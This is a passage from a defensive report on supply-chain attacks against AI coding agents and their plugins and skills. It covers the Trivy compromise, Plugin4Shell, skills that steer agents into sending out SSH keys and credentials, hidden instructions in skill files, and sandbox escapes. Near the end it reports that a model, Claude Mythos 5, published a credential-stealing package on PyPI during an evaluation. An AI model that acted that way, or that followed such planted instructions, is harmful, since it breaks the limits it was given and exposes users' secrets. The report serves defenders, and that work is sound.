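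Exposure depended on how a project referred to the scanner:

| Reference in the pipeline | Exposed to the attack? |
| --- | --- |
| trivy-action by any tag except 0.35.0 | Yes, for about 12 hours |
| setup-trivy by tag | Yes, for about 4 hours |
| trivy-action by a commit hash from before 9 April 2025 | Yes, if it also ran setup-trivy during those 4 hours |
| trivy-action by a later, safe commit hash | No |
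| Trivy's container image by content hash | No |

On 22 March, the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy's container image. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had downloaded the malicious versions, or the one tagged "latest", between 19 and 23 March might have lost CI secrets and cloud credentials. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a parallel compromise of the GitHub Action for KICS, a scanner for infrastructure configuration files.

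### Pinning the scanner

The attack worked because a tag can be changed to point to different code, whereas a commit hash always identifies the same code. A waiting period might not have helped, because the attackers copied the original author names and dates onto their commits. A check based on commit dates could therefore have treated the malware as a release from 2021 or 2022.

GitHub says its immutable releases feature, which is meant to lock a published version, protected the 0.35.0 tag. Aqua Security agrees but also gives another explanation, that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers started from and changing it might have drawn attention to the latest release. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the malicious tags, perhaps because the attackers had locked them after changing them. A full commit hash is therefore better protection than the badge.

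Pinning a step to a hash fixes only that step's own code, not the code it downloads. Older versions of trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by tag, so a project could pin trivy-action by hash and still run malware from setup-trivy. Before pinning a step, maintainers should check whether it downloads other steps or programs without specifying a fixed version.

Many official examples leave users to pin exact versions themselves. The dependency review example above uses the tags `v5` and `v6`. GitHub uses short version numbers in its examples so that projects get the latest minor version, although its advisory on the Trivy attack recommends full commit hashes. Cisco's quick-start example follows the scanner's main branch, which can change at any time, and NVIDIA's example installs SkillSpector from the latest code on GitHub. HOL, which publishes a scanner for agent plugins, instead tells users to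 pin an exact version so that the gate doesn't change between runs. Teams that pin their scanners have to update them deliberately, or the scanners will miss new kinds of malware.

### Keeping credentials away from the scanner

The attackers first got in through a misconfigured pipeline in the Trivy project in late February and obtained a privileged access token. Trivy's maintainers disclosed the incident on 1 March and then replaced their credentials, but they didn't revoke all the old ones at once. GitHub explains that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as the maintainers created them. After a theft like this, a team should revoke every old credential before issuing replacements.

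Aqua Security also warned that attackers were using stolen npm publishing tokens to spread malware through other people's packages. A scanner needs to read the project's files but doesn't need a publishing token. If the scan runs in its own job on a separate machine, and only the release job receives the token, a compromised scanner can't steal it. The scanner could still steal private source code, so pinning remains necessary.

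npm is also making stolen tokens less useful. GitHub plans to stop long-lived tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing packages directly, starting around January 2027. Projects will have two alternatives. With trusted publishing, the CI system proves its identity to npm without storing a long-lived token. With staged publishing, the pipeline uploads the package, but it becomes public only after a person approves it with two-factor authentication.

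Malware that runs inside a release job might still be able to publish through trusted publishing, because npm would recognise the job as legitimate. Staged publishing adds a person who could stop such a release. That person answers one request per release instead of one per install, so they have more time to compare the package with the code it should contain.

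## Where install-time checks fail

An install-time check examines a set of files at one moment. Its result can be correct and still not protect the user, because the agent may later follow instructions on a web page outside those files, run a different version, or read text that the reviewer didn't see. Security companies documented all of these problems in 2026. Most of the remedies take effect after the install.

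### A linked page that changed after the audit

In June 2026, AIR, the security company that later reported the TrojanPony campaign, published a test of a skill that contained nothing malicious. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from AIR's report and GitHub records, including the skill file, the pull request that proposed it and the review.

The skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to build a brand's web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. Its instructions directed the agent to take the setup steps from Stitch's online documentation and carry them out without bothering the user. But the documentation link led to a domain owned by AIR with Stitch's name in it. After the skill passed review, AIR changed the linked page.

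*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe. The skill contained little that they could flag. Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written the same steps for a new tool whose setup changes often. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where Google hosts Stitch.

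AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but the records on GitHub can't confirm that figure. *Plugin4Shell*, a later AIR notice, says the company "seized control" of these agents, but its harmless payload collected only the user's email address. The test does show that a marketplace accepted the skill and that scanners passed it. The damage a hostile page could have done would have depended on each agent's approval settings.

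Neither a pin nor a content hash would have caught the change, because the skill's own files stayed the same. A team can instead refuse skills that load instructions from elsewhere, and require authors to put the setup guide in the skill's folder. The audit and a hash can then both cover the guide. But a copied guide goes out of date, so authors have a good reason to link to live documentation, and a strict ban would exclude many useful skills.

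A softer rule lets the agent fetch pages only from approved sites. This would have blocked AIR's page unless somebody had approved the look-alike domain by mistake. It wouldn't help if an attacker took over a page on a genuine site.

Other checks may still catch what the agent does next. If a page tells the agent to install a package, a registry proxy can check that package as usual. A hook can also examine any shell command the agent runs because of the page, but it has to recognise the command as dangerous.

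### Skills that turn malicious in an update

An extension's own files can change too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published in August 2026, describes a campaign that the research group Zenity Labs found on skills.sh. Attackers copied existing skills and published the copies under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had a substantial number of downloads. The attackers then added instructions that made agents gather SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and send them away.

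An audit of the first version could have caught the borrowed name, but there was no malicious content to find. A waiting period counted from a skill's first publication wouldn't have helped either, because the wait has to restart with each new version.

One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller, since one user can install a skill several times and some installs may have come before the malicious update. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names it believes attackers had reserved for later. An empty package will pass almost any audit, so a registry that stores audit results needs to discard them when the publisher adds files.

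Attackers can also take over a skill that people already use. AIR reports that its earlier investigation involved 925 skills whose repositories someone else could take control of, and 134,000 agents that used those skills. Both numbers, like the 26,000, are the company's own.

Unpinned plugins have the same weakness. Red Hat warns that reinstalling one fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. A single malicious commit therefore reaches everyone who installs or updates the plugin while it is on that branch.

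The remedy is to audit every update before the agent loads it. Suppose an agent has 30 harmless skills and each changes once a week. That makes 1,560 audits a year. With SkillGate's average of 0.8 seconds, they would take only about 21 minutes of computer time. The false alarms are more of a burden:

30 × 52 × 0.0113 ≈ 18 a year

A single audit of each skill at install would produce about 0.3. The real difference is probably smaller, because an update usually leaves most of a skill unchanged, and text that passed before is likely to pass again. Showing the reviewer only the changed lines would also save time, but a new line may look harmless without the instructions around it.

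Some teams rescan everything on a schedule instead. Workloft runs its full SkillSpector scan at four every morning. Alfred and Bob report that a full pass takes about 5 minutes and 20 seconds with four parallel processes, and that the job sends an alert only for findings nobody has reviewed. A nightly scan can find a malicious update that arrived during the day, but the agent may have used it for hours by then, so the scan works better as a second check than as a replacement for the install-time check.

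Blocking future installs also leaves existing copies in place. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand. Deleting an extension may not be enough. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that the hooks Shai-Hulud malware adds to an agent's settings can survive removing the package that brought them. A cleanup should therefore cover hooks and other startup settings, and replace any credentials the extension could have read.

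### Plugin4Shell: agents that didn't verify the pin

A marketplace can protect users from unreviewed changes by pinning a plugin to the hash of the Git commit it reviewed. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell, which undermined this protection in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

To install a pinned plugin, the agent requests the commit with the pinned hash from Git. AIR found that whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make Git return different code for the same request. None of the four agents checked the code they received against the pinned hash, so they reported that the approved version had installed successfully. A user could therefore get different code even if the marketplace had reviewed the plugin flawlessly and recorded the correct hash.

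An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen maintainer account. AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A user who had installed a clean plugin could get the replacement without doing anything else.

AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

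| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor has made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying the commits of Git plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to its successor, Antigravity CLI |

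OpenAI's changelog directly supports AIR's account of the OpenAI fix, but the version number for the Claude Code fix comes from AIR, which says that Anthropic confirmed it on 17 June. AIR has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it describes as unaffected. According to Digital Matters, none of the vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no number in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Users deciding when to update would have found no sign in Claude Code's release notes that the June release mattered for security.

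Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that GitHub rejects the ambiguous names that the main version of the attack depends on, so plugins stored there are protected from it. Plugins on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server may not be. GitHub cited this protection in its response, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. As of 21 September, Sakis had found no report of a real attack.

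*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that looks up which commit is in the plugin's folder and stops unless it matches the pin. The check has to be in the agent. AIR points out that limiting a marketplace to plugins hosted on GitHub instead would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which has a different version of the flaw.

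Users of an unpatched agent can restrict their plugin sources to GitHub and turn off automatic updates where the agent allows it. Sakis notes that a manual update is still vulnerable, but the user knows when it happens. Replacing Gemini CLI is the only lasting solution for its users.

A verified pin proves that the agent installed the approved commit, but not that the reviewer was right to approve it. Like other pins, it doesn't cover later downloads.

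### Comparing hashes again at load

A check at installation can't detect later changes to files on the user's disk. The blog samy-blog.pages.dev proposes Seal, a specification for checking a plugin's files each time before an agent loads it. After someone has reviewed the plugin, a file named seal.json records a content hash for every file in it. The agent recalculates the hashes before each load. If any file has been changed, added or removed, the agent flags the plugin or refuses to load it.

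Comparing the code with recorded hashes would catch a substitution like the one in Plugin4Shell, because the comparison doesn't depend on what Git returns. But the hashes must come from the copy the reviewer read. If a user installs the wrong code and then records its hashes, that code will pass every later check.

Malware that can edit both the plugin and its hash record, seal.json, could make them match again. Seal addresses this by keeping the record in the project's Git repository, where reviewers can see changes and a CI job can compare the hashes independently. Some plugins may also store caches or settings in their own folders, which would cause false alarms unless the check excludes those files. Each exclusion leaves files that the hashes don't cover.

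Hashes also can't distinguish a security fix from an attack, since both change the files, so somebody has to examine each update and record new hashes. If that person approves the new hashes without reading the changes, as many people do with other prompts, the check adds a delay but little safety. Hashes are most useful together with an audit, because each version then has to be reviewed only once, and the load check confirms that the agent is still using the reviewed version.

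### Text that the reviewer doesn't see

Even a matching hash doesn't show that the reviewer and the agent read the same text. VirusTotal warns in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) that some malicious skills contain instructions that the agent receives but a human reviewer is unlikely to notice. The piece is part of a series for which VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills submitted to it. Submissions are not a random sample of any registry, so even a collection this large is weak evidence of how common such instructions are.

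A person who reviews a skill on a website may not see all the text an agent reads. A skill is a Markdown file, and many websites show Markdown as a formatted page, which can leave out parts of the source such as comments. An agent that opens the file gets the full source. Trent mentions research in which a short hidden passage in a skill file led an agent to send out SSH keys.

Reviewers can reduce the gap by reading the source instead of the formatted page, preferably in an editor that marks invisible characters. A scanner can also list any text that the formatted page omits. The list will include some harmless notes that authors left in comments, but a person can usually judge a short comment quickly.

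Another option is to remove the hidden parts and give the agent only the text that the reviewer saw. The hash should then cover the cleaned file, since a hash of the original would no longer match. Removing hidden parts could break a skill whose author used a comment for a legitimate purpose. It also does nothing about misleading text in plain view, and AIR's skill needed no hidden text.

Automated audits can also leave part of a skill unread. The OpenClaw scanner that Wang and colleagues examined skipped SKILL.md, and SkillGate's model reads only excerpts. An audit at load time can avoid this by reading exactly what the agent loads.

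In tests, scanners also miss many disguised skills, even when they read the right files. SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026) summarises a paper in which skills that looked harmless when checked separately did damage when an agent used them together. Auditing every combination soon becomes impractical, because an agent with 30 skills has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. Keeping fewer skills installed and limiting what each can do both help.

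### Limits on what an extension can reach

Once a malicious skill is installed, the agent will often carry out its instructions. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises a test of 2,826 adversarial skills in which about 96% of attacks succeeded on Gemini CLI and between 72% and 74% on Qwen Code. Some of these skills will get past the audit, so run-time limits restrict the files, programs and network connections available to them.

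For the agent as a whole, Trent recommends a container or sandbox, reduced privileges, and no direct access to long-lived tokens or cloud credentials. He describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious PyPI package. The package stole GitHub tokens, and the attacker then spread a worm through about 100 of the victim's internal repositories. A sandbox without those tokens would have given the attacker much less to use, though it might not have prevented the install.

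The tools that audit extensions need the same treatment, as the Trivy attack showed. Trent also recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July. During a security evaluation, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package on PyPI, believing it was still in a simulation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen from it gave access to further systems. By contrast, Alfred and Bob ran SkillSpector without keys or network access.

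Sandboxes also have weaknesses. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes agents that stayed inside their sandbox but wrote files that a trusted program outside it later ran. A sandbox also has to leave the agent enough access to do its work, and a malicious extension can misuse that access.

### NodeShield: separate limits for each package

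A limit on the whole agent applies equally to a package that formats dates and one that has to connect to a server. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) presents a tool that gives each package in a Node.js program its own permissions. An npm package relies on 79 others on average, according to research the paper cites, and all of them normally run with the program's full access.

NodeShield starts with a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's packages and of which packages use which others. It adds up to seven capabilities for each package:

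| Capability | What the package may do |
| --- | --- |
| `addon` | Load native code, written in a language such as C++ |
| `code` | Create and run new JavaScript code while the program is running |
| `command` | Start other programs |
| `crypto` | Use cryptographic functions |
| `file-system` | Read and change files |
| `network` | Connect to other machines |
| `system` | Read environment variables and information about the machine |

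If nobody supplies the list of capabilities, NodeShield derives one from the program's code. It then makes a copy of the program in which every file runs inside a layer that enforces the list. A package can load only the packages it is supposed to use, and its requests for system functions outside its capabilities fail.

Cornelissen and Balliu illustrate this with rate-map, a small package that converts numbers from one range to another. Its harmless version needs no access to files. A compromised release secretly loaded the package dl-tar and changed its files, which broke the installer for the PureScript programming language. NodeShield would have blocked rate-map from loading dl-tar, because rate-map didn't list it as a dependency. It would also have blocked the file changes, because rate-map had no `file-system` capability.

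In a test, NodeShield prevented 66 of 67 known supply chain attacks. It delayed long-running server programs by less than 1 millisecond per request, although some handled up to 360 fewer requests per second. Because NodeShield's limits apply while the program runs, they can also stop malicious code that waits to run until the package is imported, which npm's block on install scripts doesn't cover.

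The result is encouraging, but it comes from attacks whose authors hadn't planned for NodeShield. Cornelissen and Balliu separately tested attempts to break out of its restrictions, and NodeShield stopped all those within their threat model. That model doesn't cover native code, which can bypass the restrictions, or packages with the `command` capability, which can start another program that NodeShield doesn't control. A build tool may have good reasons to use native code and start other programs.

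NodeShield also depends on human review. If a malicious package is already present when NodeShield derives its list of capabilities from the code, the list may include everything the malware needs. A reviewer then has to notice, for example, that the list grants network access to a package for converting numbers. Reviewing updates seems manageable, since each update required reviewers to consider less than one capability on average. A new dependency required between 0 and 13, and an existing program with hundreds of packages would take much more effort at the start.

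Most people could say whether a number converter should read files, just as they could answer YoloFS's prompt about the SSH key. The decision is harder when the package has a legitimate use for the capability. A package that uploads backups needs access to both files and the network, and NodeShield's capabilities don't distinguish one folder or server from another.

NodeShield is designed for server programs, and Cornelissen and Balliu didn't test it on agents. An MCP server written for Node.js might run under it, but many such servers exist to read files or start commands, so they would need the broadest capabilities. NodeShield doesn't restrict install scripts that npm runs before NodeShield starts the program, or a skill's written instructions, which the agent carries out with its own tools. Those tools need limits set in the agent or operating system.

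### Which gate can catch which failure

The table compares the failures with the four possible locations for a gate. For the agent's tool interface, it includes load-time checks and run-time limits.

| Failure | Package manager | Wrapper or registry proxy | Agent's tool interface | CI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A linked page changes after the audit | Only if the page leads to a package install | Only if the page leads to an install it covers | Can restrict which sites the agent reads and which commands it runs | Can flag the link, but not later changes to the page |
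| An update makes a harmless extension malicious | Can delay new package versions | Can check the new version if the update passes through it | Can refuse files whose hashes have changed | Can scan the update if the project stores the files |
| The agent doesn't verify a plugin's pin | No, because it doesn't install the plugin | Usually not, because the plugin comes from a Git host | Yes, if the agent compares the commit with the pin | Only for plugin files stored in the project |
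| The reviewer doesn't see all the text | No, because it doesn't judge content | Only if its audit reads the source | Can audit the exact text that the agent loads | Only if the scan reads the source |
| Skills do harm only in combination | No | Not if it audits each skill separately | Can limit the resulting action | Only if the scan considers the skills together |
| Package code waits until import | No, if it only blocks install scripts | Only if the verdict covers the package's code | Can limit the damage | Only if an audit covers the package's code |
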